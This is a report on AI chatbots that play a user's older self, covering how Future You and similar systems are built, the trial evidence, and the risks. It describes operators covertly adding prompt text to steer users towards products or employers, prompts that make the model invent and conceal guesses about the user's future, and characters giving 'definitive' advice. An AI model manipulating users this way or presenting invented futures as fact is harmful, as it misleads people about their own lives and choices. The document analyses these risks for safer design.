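# AI Simulations of a User's Older Self: Harms and Safeguards

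## What a simulated older self is and what harms are feared

A simulated older self is an AI character that speaks as its user at a later age, in text, voice or video. Suppose a 25-year-old hopes to teach high school biology in Boston. She answers an online questionnaire about her past and her plans, uploads a portrait, and opens a chat window where her face, aged with wrinkles and white hair, appears beside the incoming messages. She asks whether teaching was the right choice. Her simulated 60-year-old self replies with a story about a struggling student who eventually passed the course, and another about a class trip to a nature preserve. Neither event has happened. A large language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, made them up shortly beforehand from her questionnaire answers.

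*Future You* (Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues, 2024) gives the teacher's ambition and the two anecdotes as an example of what its system produces. The researchers built the system at the MIT Media Lab with partners in Thailand and California. They call the invented life story a "future memory", a first-person account that the simulated older self treats as its past. Editing the portrait to make the person look older is called age progression. Some later versions add a voice clone, synthetic speech that imitates the user's voice.

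A simulated older self resembles other AI characters, but the differences matter when adapting a safeguard from one to another. A companion character, such as those on Replika and Character.AI, plays a friend, a partner or a fictional figure. It is someone other than the user, however close the user feels to it. A replica of a dead person is based on someone with a real past. With HereAfter AI, people record their stories while alive, and relatives can later ask the app questions and hear answers in the recorded voice. The family may well notice a false memory. Users of MiniiMe, an app that builds chat characters from their old journal entries, can also check what a character says against the journal. Nobody can check an older self's account of the 2050s against a memory or a record. A digital assistant has no life story and simply answers questions or carries out tasks.

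Researchers often call the simulated older self a "digital twin", but the term is a poor fit because an engineer's digital twin copies an existing machine, and the user's older self doesn't exist yet.

### Future self-continuity

These systems are based on the psychological idea of future self-continuity, which is how connected a person feels to their future self. Questionnaires usually divide it into similarity (how alike the two selves seem), vividness (how clearly the person can picture their future self) and positivity (how much they like that future self). Someone can score high on one part and low on another, for example if they have a very clear picture of themselves at 60 but dislike what they see.

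Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked about similarity to the self at age 60, but about vividness and liking for the self ten years ahead. Their combined score therefore mixes two time horizons and also needs careful interpretation.

Psychologists want to raise future self-continuity because people who have more of it tend to save more, do better in their studies and report better mental health. One reason, according to Hal Hershfield, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a co-author of *Future You*, is that the brain processes our older self as a stranger, and few people save money for strangers. He and his collaborators reported this finding in research described by UCLA Anderson Review. Much of the evidence linking continuity to these benefits is correlational, however, and people with secure lives may find it easier both to picture old age and to save for it.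 Experiments provide stronger evidence, but raising continuity does not necessarily improve other outcomes. In the first trial of *Future You*, continuity rose without any detectable gain in optimism, self-esteem or attention to future consequences.

Early attempts to raise people's sense of continuity with their future self used written exercises. Students who wrote a letter to their future self and then replied as that self gained more in continuity and career planning than students who wrote only the first letter. Such exercises depend heavily on imagination, which varies from person to person, so researchers began to provide images. Bank customers who saw aged images of themselves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account than a comparison group. Convicted offenders in virtual reality spoke with an aged avatar of themselves, switching between its perspective and their own,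 and reported less drinking and overspending a week later. Pataranutaporn and colleagues, who recount these studies, presented the chatbot as a way to avoid both the headset and the effort of imagining. The trial *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self* (2026) still used virtual reality, testing it alongside a smartphone app, and suggested conversational AI as a possible addition.

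The safety concern is that the person does less of the imagining at each step. A student who answers her own letter writes both halves of the exchange, while a user of Future You fills in a questionnaire and software writes the life story. In a later paper from the same laboratory, also called *Future You* for short, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) warned that their own technology may shift authorship of that story from the user to the algorithm.

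### Who offers such systems

Universities run the systems that researchers have studied most closely. On its *Future You* project page, the MIT Media Lab reports more than 60,000 users in 190 countries and describes the project as oriented towards young people. The public site was open in July 2026, and the lab now lists voice among the data it collects from users at the start. Albrecht and colleagues compared text, voice and a talking portrait. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (2025), Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues let people weighing a decision talk to one or more older selves, each of whom had supposedly lived with a different choice.

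Other groups have kept the idea but changed the form. *Letters from Future Self* (Jeon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) returned to the letter exercise, with a language model writing the reply. *Future Me, a Prospection-Based Chatbot to Promote Mental Well-Being in Youth* (Dechant, Lash and colleagues, 2025), from University College London, simulated a future self in a text-message conversation, without using a questionnaire to inform it.

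Companies also sell simulated older selves. MyFutureSelf, a subscription app on Apple's store in 2026, combines habit coaching with a chat or voice character that its developer describes as "the version of you that has already done the work". Users get daily tasks, reminders and a count of how many days in a row they have kept going. It cost from $6.99 for a week to $59.99 for a year, and its age rating there was 9+, whereas Pataranutaporn and colleagues had tested their system on adults aged 18 to 30. The developer also calls the product a "companion", so the distinction between an older self and a companion character, though clear enough in theory, is already blurred in commercial products.

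Calling Clones (2025), which began with a product for building a team of AI clones, launched phone calls with a future self on 20 May 2026. Their stated aim is to let people interrupt an impulse by talking to the person they want to become. Two related products fall partly or wholly outside the definition. The start-up in Boston University's *Mirai* profile lets users talk with a clone of their own voice that plays their best self, at no particular age. App A Day's *Future Self*, with the slogan "Stop trying to imagine your future. Watch it instead," sells pictures and videos of a desired future rather than a conversation.

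People don't need a special product to simulate an older self, though. The first version of Future You ran on GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, and the older self came largely from written instructions describing the user at 60. Anyone can now type similar instructions into an ordinary chatbot and get a more fluent result, without the consent form or fixed end point of a study. This use is also the hardest to count, or to regulate as a product category.

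### Dependence, distorted self-perception and manipulation

Emotional dependence is a strong need for a chatbot that continues despite harm to the user's life or relationships. For example, a student might take every quarrel with her boyfriend to her simulated older self and gradually stop calling her friends about them. Over-reliance is milder. The student would feel fine but no longer decide anything without asking the chatbot. The little direct evidence on continued use suggests that use declines instead. When Dechant and colleagues gave 14 postgraduates their chatbot for a week, requests fell from 40 on the first day to 12 on the seventh. But they had recruited people without current mental health problems, and half the participants in their companion study felt the chatbot lacked something human. The prototype was also easy to put aside, so these results are weak evidence of how people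 would use a paid app with reminders and streaks.

Distorted self-perception means the user comes to see her own wishes, abilities or prospects less accurately. The journalist Jess Kinghorn gives an example in PC Gamer's *I chatted to an MIT-built AI version of my future*. She had written in the questionnaire that she did not want children. The simulated older self said it had "started a family", and when she pressed it, it generated a memory of changing its mind after looking after a friend's children. Kinghorn was annoyed and unpersuaded, but she worried more about how she would have taken the conversation when she was younger.

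The distortion can also be flattering. Kinghorn says she was touched when the same chatbot expressed complete faith that she would finish her novel, although its only basis was her statement that she wanted to write one. Anne Wilson, a social psychologist who has studied the letter exercise, worries about such unrealistic expectations. She said in Science News' *Struggling with a hard life choice?* that a chatbot could do good by helping people picture attainable goals, but could do harm by reinforcing unattainable fantasies. According to Science News, the decision study showed only positive futures because imagining bad ones can cause distress. This protects the user's mood during the session but makes an inflated picture of the future more likely.

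Emotional manipulation steers a user towards a choice through her feelings rather than through reasons she could inspect and reject. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe a hypothetical career-counselling service with commercial ties to certain employers. The service generates its most vivid and contented older selves for jobs at those employers. A user warms to one, applies, and believes the decision was entirely her own. Their trial gives some support for the mechanism. People who met only the older self from one option moved towards that option more often than people who just imagined the future.

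These harms can make one another worse. Poonsiriwong and colleagues worry that a user who has grown attached to a simulated older self will find its advice harder to judge independently. If they are right, a safeguard against dependence would also protect against manipulation.

### A speaker with the user's face and the user's future

Most of these worries apply to any persuasive chatbot. A simulated older self is also presented as the user, and as someone who knows how the user's life turned out.

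We can dismiss a stranger's advice because the stranger does not know us. It is harder to dismiss advice from a character that has our name and face and can bring up the low point we described ten minutes ago. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that influence through the user's own face, voice and values is particularly hard to detect or resist. This is plausible, but they measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they could spot the influence. The likeness may also make the character less persuasive. Albrecht and colleagues cite research in which participants found avatars with their own face more uncanny than avatars with a stranger's. People also know themselves well, which is how Kinghorn caught the error about children.

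People's knowledge of themselves stops at the present, however. A simulated older self talks about the user's future as if it had already happened, so it can say "I regretted it" when a human adviser can only say "you may regret this." For Popular Science's *I spoke to a 60-year-old AI version of myself*, the reporter Mack DeGeurin asked his older self about regrets. It replied that he had neglected his mother to finish his first book and that she had died before it came out. No designer had planned to make him feel guilty about writing; the model produced a regret from his ambition and his family. DeGeurin found the exchange unsettling, though he wasn't convinced by the simulation because he recognised his own questionnaire answers in most of what it said. Someone with a sick parent could be affected quite differently.

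Future You's developers know about this problem. Participants were told beforehand that they would be talking to a simulation, and the instructions for the character's opening message briefly mentioned that the future might turn out differently. Yet the same instructions described the 60-year-old as someone who can give "definitive advice and life lessons". The MIT Media Lab's project page, by contrast, presents the AI as a mirror, not a counsellor that provides solutions. Users who have just received definitive advice from their simulated 60-year-old selves may not see the AI that way.

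### How little direct evidence there is

In the 2024 trial, 73 people talked to a simulation of their older self for 10 to 30 minutes. Albrecht and colleagues had 69 people do so, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues recruited 192, including those who only imagined the future. Conversations in both studies lasted about 7 to 10 minutes. All three teams surveyed participants straight afterwards, which can detect a jump in anxiety, at least on average, but not dependence, which takes longer to develop, or harm from a false belief that someone acts on two years later. Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine distress, unrealistic expectations or confusion about identity. The longest period of use in any of these studies was the week that 14 students spent with Future Me.

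Some of the warnings, however, date from the technology's introduction. In their first paper, Pataranutaporn and colleagues listed three possible misuses and called on other researchers to investigate them: inaccurate futures that harm present behaviour, endorsement of bad behaviour, and over-reliance on the system for decisions. They did not list deliberate steering by whoever runs the system, which entered the discussion a year later, when the decision study showed that a simulated older self could change what people said they would choose.

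## How the older self is built, step by step

The first version of Future You, which Pataranutaporn and colleagues described in 2024, creates an older self in four stages: a questionnaire, an aged portrait, a life story and a chat. Later systems replaced most of the components but kept this order. At every stage, the designer makes choices that users rarely see, and some of those choices allow the harms described above.

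### The questionnaire

The questions appear one at a time, each with an empty text box and an example answer in grey. The first set covers the present: name, age, pronouns, location and the most important people in the user's life. The user also describes a low point, a turning point and something they are proud of. These topics come from the Life Story Interview, an established method of recording autobiographies. The second set covers the career, finances, family and personal life the user would like to have at 60.

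Almost everything the language model receives about the user's future is therefore a wish. The topics the researchers list don't include what the user wants to avoid, what she can afford, or how likely she thinks each goal is. A designer could add such questions, but that would mean collecting more sensitive answers. Asking isn't enough, though, as the PC Gamer journalist Kinghorn found when her simulated older self had children.

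In the Korean letter study, Jeon and colleagues instead had participants write a profile of themselves three years ahead, covering their job, home, daily activities and how family, friends and colleagues would see them. The form included two reminders to keep it realistic. The researchers added each person's scores on personality and values tests and their answers about their progress in career planning. Looking three years ahead also leaves much less to invent than looking thirty years ahead, and most participants were students close to graduation who had some idea of what came next.

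The public Future You site now also asks about personality and values, according to the MIT Media Lab's *Say Hello to Your Future Self*. On its project page, the lab recommends more detailed survey answers to users who complain that the older self doesn't seem like them. More detail probably improves the likeness, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate, and a user who has just written about herself at length may assume that it does. Science News described what information to feed the bots as the open question, and nobody has yet compared different questionnaires.

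### The aged portrait

StyleCLIP, an image-editing model, ages the user's portrait in a few seconds while the screen plays a time-warp animation. The finished picture appears enlarged, and the user can look at it for as long as she likes before moving on.

StyleCLIP works only from the photograph, without information on whether the user smokes or how her parents aged, so it applies a generic old age to her face. The animation nevertheless presents the edit as a trip through time. Some users may find the picture upsetting. A convincing face may also make the story that follows more convincing, since the user sees the face first. A designer could label the picture as an edited photo, make it optional or leave it out. The portrait's effect is unclear because all three versions of the older self that Albrecht and colleagues compared in their 2025 trial included a portrait.

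### The prompt behind the life story

Pataranutaporn and colleagues generated the life story from a prompt, the text a language model receives before it starts to write. They wrote the prompt as a template and filled in its blanks with the user's survey answers. It opens as an interview with the user, "who is a successful" member of the chosen profession. It then gives the user's age as 60 and adds the "definitive advice" line quoted earlier.

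The word "successful" in the template settles the main question, whether the user achieved her goal, before the model generates any text. The would-be biology teacher wrote only that she would like to teach, but the template describes her as having taught successfully. A more neutral version could describe her as someone who once hoped to teach and leave open whether she did.

Other blanks turn hopes into facts in the same way. The place where the user would like to live becomes the character's current address, and the daily life she would like becomes the character's daily life. The template quotes her professional, financial and family goals as things she said when she was young, which leaves the model to fill in whether they came true. Because the word "successful" comes earlier, the model's output probably usually has them come true.

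The template also projects the user's present life into the future in ways the researchers may not have intended. It describes the low point from the questionnaire as the most important one in the person's life, so for a 25-year-old, nothing worse happens in the next 35 years. It also describes the people who matter most to her today, in the present tense, as the most important people in her life at 60, which leaves no obvious room for a divorce or a parent's death. A reporter for The Independent found a similar problem in the public version. His wife wanted to know which of them would die first, and the older self had no answer because she was still alive in the simulated future.

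The word "definitive" causes a different problem. A 60-year-old can be definite about her own past, but this character has none, and its advice concerns a decision the user has yet to make. Some users will welcome the certainty, and one participant in the Korean study wished their future self would simply say "Do this" or "Don't do that". The template could instead have the character describe what it might have learned and then ask what the user thinks.

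The questionnaire supplies few of the details of the older self's life. MIT News' *AI simulation gives people a glimpse of their potential future self* explains that ChatGPT can play the part because its training data include many people talking about their lives and careers, with good and bad experiences. The older self's memories therefore come largely from other people's accounts. Asking for an interview with a successful professional probably favours stories in which hardship appears mainly as something the speaker overcame.

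Whoever runs the system can also add a sentence to the template without the user noticing. MIT News gives the example of a company showing a potential customer a future in which everything went well because she bought its product. Steering could also happen by accident. In *What Would You Tell Your Future Self?*, the MIT Media Lab describes adapting Future You for retail employees with 113 Spring, a wellness business in New York, to support new hires, career guidance and long-term career growth. The designer of such a version has to decide whether an employee's older self may have left the company. If the designer inserted the job title and the employer's name after "successful" in the original template, the older self would probably not say she had left.

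### From an answer to a memory

The software generates anecdotes, which the completed template lacks. For each questionnaire topic, it adds probing questions to what the user wrote and sends the result to GPT-3.5, which returns one memory per request. The software then joins these memories into the backstory that the character draws on in conversation.

In her two-sentence answer, the teacher named the job and wrote that she was very excited to teach kids and help them learn about the natural world. In the resulting memory, she is a retired biology teacher. The model turned her wish to help kids learn into the struggling student who passes the class, and her interest in the natural world into the trip to a nature preserve. The memory feels personal because each anecdote extends something she wrote. But the model also invented a whole career, its end and the pride on the student's face, and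 it left out pay, difficult colleagues, and the possibility that she was doing something else by 40. She could easily read the memory as evidence that teaching suits her, although it is mostly her own enthusiasm with invented details added.

To shorten the wait, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write all the memories at the same time. The model therefore writes about the user's family without access to what it is writing about her career, and could place her in Boston in one memory and abroad in another. They describe no check for such contradictions. Writing the memories one after another would be slower but more consistent. However, consistency makes the story more believable without making it more likely to come true, and a contradiction at least reminds the user that she is reading fiction.

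Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose letting users flag mistakes, ask for a new version or edit the story themselves. This would probably work best before the chat starts, because the user could then read the life story as a draft she can change or delete, rather than hear it as someone's memories.

### Filling the gaps

No questionnaire covers a whole life, so the model will eventually need a fact that the user never supplied. It can tell the user that the information is missing, but Future You often invents it. In The Wall Street Journal's *AI Has Shown Me My Future*, the reporter's simulated 80-year-old self told her that she would retire at 65, have six grandchildren and live in the suburbs. The Independent's reporter heard about a tenth wedding anniversary in a private villa in Bali. His real tenth anniversary was a year away, and he immediately began looking into holidays in Indonesia.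 Nobody was harmed, but his response shows how quickly an invented detail can influence a real plan.

The prompts from the Korean study are unusually explicit about unmet goals. Jeon and colleagues told the model, GPT-4o in the letter version, to act as the participant's "doppelgänger" from three years ahead and answer their letter in about 200 words. The reply should describe daily life in the future, acknowledge present worries, and say which goals the older self has reached and which are still in progress. The researchers repeatedly asked for a positive but realistic future, "grounded in their present situation", and added that the character need not always be positive or nice. These instructions are better than simply calling the older self "successful", chiefly because they allow for goals the person hasn't reached.

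Yet under the same prompt, the model must use its "best guesses and imagination" wherever the profile lacks an answer, and it must not mention the gap or reveal that it is working from a profile. The researchers sensibly wanted to avoid vague and irrelevant replies, but as a result the participant can't tell which details come from her own answers and which the model made up. The word "realistic" doesn't help much here, because a realistic tone makes guesses hard to spot.

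The chat version used similar instructions, and its answers show their effect. When one participant asked how many years it would take to pass an exam, the older self answered that it could happen within two years, given the participant's effort and dedication. When the same person asked whether to do an internship first, it recommended the exam, citing "my experience", though it had none. Jeon and colleagues report that some participants treated the older self as a fortune-teller and warn that this could weaken their own judgement. The warning is fair, but the instructions also contributed, because a model instructed to guess plausibly and hide the guessing will behave like a fortune-teller when somebody asks for a prediction.

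A safer prompt would let the character fill some gaps by inventing details such as a colleague or a hobby, which does little damage in most conversations. On exam results, illness, deaths, money and dates, the character could say that it cannot know and ask, for example, what the user would do if the exam took four years. This would interrupt the illusion, but that may be worth it on these topics.

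The Korean prompts also instruct the model to copy the participant's attitude, including a negative or cynical one. This protects against relentless cheerfulness, but a participant who is gloomy this month could meet a gloomy future self and conclude that the mood never lifted.

*MemoryForge* (2026), a system for giving simulated people a lifelong memory, suggests another way to fill gaps. Its first prompt infers only the missing facts about a person and keeps whatever the description already contains. A second prompt ties the person to plausible paths for their country, region, birth era, education and occupation. Applied to the biology teacher, this approach would at least cover qualifications and how teaching careers usually go. However, it was not designed for simulated older selves, and nobody knows what schools will be like in the 2050s. A plausible path for people like the user can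 also be a stereotype, which would serve her badly if she hopes to do better than her background would predict.

### Opening messages, free chat and exit

Once the backstory is ready, the software sends the character four scripted requests, and the answers become its first messages. In the first, the character introduces itself and briefly cautions that the future might turn out differently. In the second, it tells the user what it dreamed of "when I was your age" and how that worked out. In the third, it shares the happiest family stories of the past 30 years and offers the user some motivation. In the last, it explains how its life project affected other people and why the project matters.

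The request for happy family stories is applied to every user, including those who have broken with their families or don't want one. This may explain why Kinghorn's older self had children. In the version that DeGeurin tried for Popular Science, ten paragraph-length messages arrived before he could type anything. By that point the older self has described its life, and the user can mainly ask for more detail. The designer could instead choose the opening topics from the user's answers, or let the user ask the first question.

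The developers also restrict what the character will talk about. Pataranutaporn told MIT News that the team wanted to guide users towards certain topics rather than have them ask who the next president will be. DeGeurin found that the chatbot refused most of his questions about politics and current events, but it invented his mother's death, which was far more likely to upset him. Banning subjects works well for politics but badly for regret, illness and family, because people come to talk about them.

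Once the user can type, the window works like an ordinary messaging app. Her photo appears beside her messages, and the aged version appears beside the replies. A typing animation plays while the model generates text, although nobody is typing and a plain loading symbol would also show that a reply is coming.

After 16 messages, a button appears that lets the user thank her future self and move on. She can ignore it and keep talking. This mattered little in the trial because the researchers had set a time limit, but in a public version without one, the conversation could continue indefinitely. The button also comes late for anyone who is upset by the fourth message, and having to say thank you makes leaving feel slightly like leaving a person. An "End conversation" button visible from the start would solve these last two problems.

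### What changed in 2025

Albrecht and colleagues rebuilt the system with newer parts. They replaced GPT-3.5 with Anthropic's Claude 4 and used Google's Nano Banana to age the photograph. In the voice version, ElevenLabs software cloned the participant's voice from a recording, copying its timbre, rhythm and pitch. The avatar version also animated the aged portrait so its lips moved with the speech.

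To compare language models, the researchers had Claude 4, GPT-3.5, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 each hold ten-turn conversations with five simulated participants based on real profiles. GPT-4 then scored the conversations on eleven measures covering emotions, future self-continuity, trust, persuasion, realism and human likeness. Claude 4 averaged 6.15 and GPT-3.5 averaged 4.37, which is the 40.8% improvement the researchers report. Being more persuasive raised a model's score, but none of the measures assessed whether the life story was likely or the advice sound, so the test favours the most convincing model. With five simulated users and a language model as judge, the results are also weak evidence of how real people would respond.

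The 2025 paper repeats the biology teacher's answer word for word. The new memory has the same student and nature preserve, but the teacher now finds the student's pride "unforgettable", and the children's curiosity reminds her why she chose the job. This memory may be a polished copy of the old example rather than fresh output. Either way, the improved writing adds no information about her future.

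Participants rated the avatar no more realistic than text, and they complained of delays and lip movements that didn't match the words. The format did seem to affect what people discussed. Career and business made up 52.6% of the messages in text, while reflections on life and the future were more common with the voice and the avatar. Each group had only 23 people, so a few talkative participants could have shifted these figures. If the pattern holds, a cloned voice leads people to discuss more personal subjects, where an invented detail can do more damage. Text is the more cautious starting point, and it doesn't require a recording of the user's voice.

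Poonsiriwong and colleagues also changed the structure. Their users first name a decision they face in the coming year and two options, such as becoming a doctor or an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then writes a separate life story for each option whose older self the user will meet. Every story turns out well in achievements, everyday feelings and sense of purpose. One sample older self has published 15 papers and earned tenure, drinks coffee on the porch with a partner, and finds deep meaning in teaching. The researchers wanted to show the best realistic version of each path without ranking them. But because every story turns out well, the user can't compare what might go wrong on each path, and many decisions require that comparison.

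For one group, the software also proposed a third option based on the user's answers. Someone who loved teaching and was torn between medicine and engineering might meet an older self who was a bioengineering professor. One in five people in this group chose the new option. It may have been a good choice for them, but they should know that a language model generated it, and why.

Smaller design choices have a similar effect. The would-be doctor's older self wears a lab coat in a clinic, so the picture shows that she qualified. The avatar introduces itself as the user from 30 years in the future, ready to explain "how things turned out". If the user says nothing for 20 seconds, it remarks that big decisions can be overwhelming and adds, "I'm here for you if you want to chat." The line was presumably meant kindly, but 20 seconds is a short time to think about medical school, and the avatar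 interrupts that thinking to offer company. A designer could let the avatar stay silent or give the user a pause button.

### Where each step can fail

A tester can look in transcripts and interviews for the signs in the last column, but nobody has yet validated them as measures of harm.

| Step | Choice | Possible harm | Sign that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Ask only for hopes, or also for limits and dislikes | The model turns wishes into facts | Every stated goal has come true |
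| Aged portrait | Show a realistic face, a labelled edit or no face | Distress, or undeserved trust in the story | Users call it "what I'll look like" |
| Prompt template | "Successful" and "definitive", or an open outcome | Inflated expectations and deference to advice | Across many test users, hardly any older self changes career or fails |
| Future memory | Guess and hide it, or admit gaps and allow edits | Users plan around invented facts | Exact dates, exam results or deaths with no basis in the answers |
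| Opening messages | Same topics for everyone, or topics the user picks | Painful or unwanted stories | Users' first replies are corrections |
| Free chat | Fill silences, or leave time to think | Pressure and attachment | Users apologise for pausing |
| Exit | Late and optional, or always visible with a time limit | Users stay while upset, or stay too long | People close the page early, or sessions keep getting longer |
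| Voice and face | Text, cloned voice or moving portrait | More intimate disclosure, discomfort | Users reveal more than they later wish they had |
| Separate selves | One option or all of them, with or without risks | Steering towards the option on show | Choices follow whichever older self people met |

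## Deciding whether a simulation is needed

Designers can already use simpler methods to help people feel closer to their later selves, such as asking them to write a letter, showing them an aged photograph of themselves, or guiding them through imagining an event in their future. A simulated older self therefore has to add enough benefit over one of these exercises to justify the invented memories and the risk of dependence. Better results than a control group, whose members don't use the simulation, are not enough. Few researchers have tested the simulation directly against these exercises, so much of the evidence comes from comparing separate studies of different people.

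### Aged photographs and savings

Researchers first tested the idea of showing people their older selves on decisions about money. For *Increasing Saving Behavior Through Age-Progressed Renderings of the Future Self* (2011), Hershfield and colleagues showed people aged images of themselves and then asked them to divide up money. Working-age adults who saw the images put about 33% more of their pay into retirement than a control group, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*. The pay was imaginary, and the Money and Pensions Service, in *Increasing saving with 'future-self' computer aged photos*, classes the experiments as laboratory tests of a hypothetical choice.

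*Looking Back From the Future* (Ganschow, Cornet and colleagues, 2021) recounts that in one of the 2011 experiments, people who saw an aged image felt 1.1 points more similar to their future self, on a seven-point scale, than people who didn't. That difference statistically accounted for their larger retirement allocation.

The 16% increase in retirement contributions mentioned earlier comes from a real-world trial in Mexico in August 2018, reported in *Saving for retirement* (Robalino, Fishbane, Hershfield and colleagues, 2023). The trial randomly split 48,853 clients of a pension fund into two groups. One group received eight messages over a month inviting them to take a selfie and see it aged by about 20 years. The aged picture appeared above the question of how much they wanted to save so that this person could live well. The other group received ordinary reminders to save.

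In the reminder group, 355 people (1.5%) made a one-time contribution, compared with 412 (1.7%) in the selfie group. The 16% increase is 57 extra savers among more than 24,000 people. The researchers had not registered one-time contributions as an outcome before the trial. They had registered sign-ups for recurring deposits and whether people made any voluntary contribution, and neither changed significantly. The result for one-time contributions is also fragile. If four fewer people in the selfie group had made one, the difference would have missed the usual threshold for significance in a simple comparison of the two percentages.

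However, only 28% of the selfie group took a selfie, so the effect on people who saw their aged face may have been larger than the average. The invitations were also more intriguing than the reminders, so it is hard to know how much the picture itself contributed. The filter and its web page cost only about $7,000.

Other studies have had mixed results. *Does enhancing the vividness in connection with the future self increase savings behavior?* describes an experiment with 415 customers of an investment firm. Some read a text about their future selves, some read the text and saw an aged image, and a control group got neither. The treatments raised people's intentions to save but had only a modest, short-lived effect on how much they invested.

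Seeing an aged photo of themselves can also make people feel less close to their future selves. In *Emotional reactions to the aged future self matter*, Yeung and Chung (2025) showed Hong Kong workers, whose average age was 41, either an aged or a current photo of themselves. Those who saw the aged photo felt more negative about their future selves, and this negativity was associated with feeling less close to them. A designer who adds an aged portrait to help users feel closer to their future selves should check that it doesn't have the opposite effect.

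### Letters and imagination

Writing a letter to or from a future self can improve mood without a portrait or a reply. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Yuta Chishima, Anne Wilson and a colleague asked people to write to their future self, to write from their future self to their present one, or to write about daily life. According to Pataranutaporn and colleagues' summary of the study, both kinds of future letter immediately reduced negative feelings and increased positive ones compared with the letter about daily life.

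The evidence for guided imagination covers a wider range of behaviour. A meta-analysis cited in *It will be worth it, in the end* suggests that imagining personal future events improves health choices, such as how much to eat, about as much as it improves choices about money. In one study, people who did the exercise ate fewer calories in a food court. *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* lists further experiments in which imagining or writing about the future self increased saving and exercise, and reduced cheating and procrastination. In the decision trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who only imagined the future also felt more continuity with their future selves.

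The best argument for adding technology is still that some people struggle to imagine their future. Ganschow and colleagues ran one of the few tests of this argument, asking participants to act as their successful future self and describe how they got there, either in virtual reality or without a headset. According to Pataranutaporn and colleagues, the exercise made the future self more vivid and more likeable in both settings, but only the virtual reality version made it feel more similar to the present self.

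### Three weeks with an older self

People usually finish a letter or look at a photograph in one sitting, but FutureU, a Dutch project separate from Future You, let students interact with an older self for three weeks. The app turned a selfie into an avatar ten years older, which chatted with the student and sent notifications. In the pilot version, the developers wrote the whole chat in advance, so every student received the same content whatever they typed. An older self scripted this way can't make up events in the user's life, such as a parent's death or a failed exam.

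In the pilot, however, students who used the app lost more commitment to their goal for the year than students who only set goals. *A Novel Smartphone-Based Intervention Aimed at Increasing Future Orientation* (Mertens, Siezenga and colleagues, 2023) compared the app with goal-setting alone among 176 first-year students. On a seven-point scale, commitment fell from 5.96 to 5.34 in the app group and from 6.05 to 5.81 in the control group. The gap was 0.68 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological intervention, and was still 0.64 three months later. The main benefit was a small gain in vividness after the first week.

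Mertens and colleagues offer two explanations for the students' fall in commitment to their goals. In the third week, the app prompted students to list the obstacles to their goals, and some may have concluded that their goals were out of reach. Thinking about the future may also have changed what they wanted. Giving up a goal that no longer fits can be healthy, so a fall in commitment isn't always harmful. But the researchers didn't ask whether the students had replaced their goals, and anyone repeating the study should ask this.

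The project's larger trial, *Stimulating Future-Oriented Thinking and Goal-Achievement Through the Future Self*, has the longest follow-up in this group of studies. The researchers assigned 321 students to a revised app, a virtual reality version or goal-setting alone, and surveyed them for six months after the three-week programme. By its end, students in both future-self groups pictured their future selves more vividly, felt more connected to them and felt better about them. These gains were 0.35 to 0.49 standard deviations larger than in the goal-setting group. Over the next six months, students lost roughly two-thirds or more of the gains in vividness and connectedness, but they continued to feel better about their future selves.

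Behaviour changed less. The researchers found no effect on grades, impulsivity or self-defeating behaviour such as skipping classes. The virtual reality group did better on its weekly goals, but this may be because a researcher had helped those students set the goals before each session, while the others set theirs alone. The fall in goal commitment did not recur, though the statistical model for that outcome fitted the data poorly. Students reported no adverse events.

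Neither FutureU trial used a language model to write the older self's life, so the findings can't show what a more personal, more talkative character would do over six months. But they give a reason to doubt that a jump in users' sense of continuity with their older self after one conversation will last, or change behaviour even if it lasts.

### What Future You added to its own questionnaire

For the first trial of Future You, Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 400 people and kept 344 after excluding those who failed attention checks or had technical problems. One group filled in the life questionnaire and then talked to their simulated 60-year-old self for 10 to 30 minutes. A second talked to a generic chatbot, a third filled in the questionnaire without a conversation, and a control group only answered the surveys before and after. The table shows the average change in each group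 on seven-point scales.

| Measure | Future You (73 people) | Generic chatbot (103) | Questionnaire only (76) | Surveys only (92) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | −0.68 | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.21 |
| Negative emotion overall | −0.63 | −0.38 | −0.07 | +0.07 |
| Future self-continuity | +0.42 | +0.06 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Similarity | +0.58 | +0.03 | +0.13 | −0.06 |
| Vividness | +0.47 | +0.15 | +0.33 | +0.10 |
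| Optimism | +0.24 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.09 |
| Self-esteem | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.06 | −0.03 |
| Insight | +0.03 | +0.04 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Anxiety fell most in the Future You group, and significantly more than in the passive control group. The difference from the generic chatbot is less certain (p = 0.059). If the two chatbots had the same effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. For negative emotion overall, the generic chatbot also did better than the surveys alone, and the researchers report no significant difference between it and Future You. Some of the relief may therefore come from chatting with anything responsive for a while.

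The result for continuity is stronger. Continuity rose by 0.42 points with Future You and hardly changed with the generic chatbot, so conversation alone doesn't explain the gain. But the group that only filled in the questionnaire gained 0.22 points, significantly more than the passive control group. People got about half the benefit from writing about their lives and hopes, without talking to a simulated older self. A designer could offer the questionnaire by itself, without sending the answers to a language model.

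The conversation mainly made people feel more similar to their future selves. Vividness rose only slightly more than with the questionnaire, a difference Pataranutaporn and colleagues report as not significant. It isn't clear that people need to feel more similar. The same researchers cite evidence that people are more likely to act on their intentions when they feel connected to their future self but different from it. A 25-year-old who wants to stop smoking may be helped more by an older self who has changed.

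Future You had no detectable effect on optimism or self-esteem, and the generic chatbot's results were almost identical. Insight and positive emotion didn't improve either. The groups did differ in their sense of being able to pursue their goals, but only because the generic chatbot group did better than the group that only completed surveys.

The data warrant caution because the groups differ in size, from 73 people in Future You to 103 with the generic chatbot, and the exclusions may have removed more frustrated users from Future You than from the other groups. Future You had the most steps at which something could go wrong, including a photo upload. The paper doesn't break the exclusions down by group.

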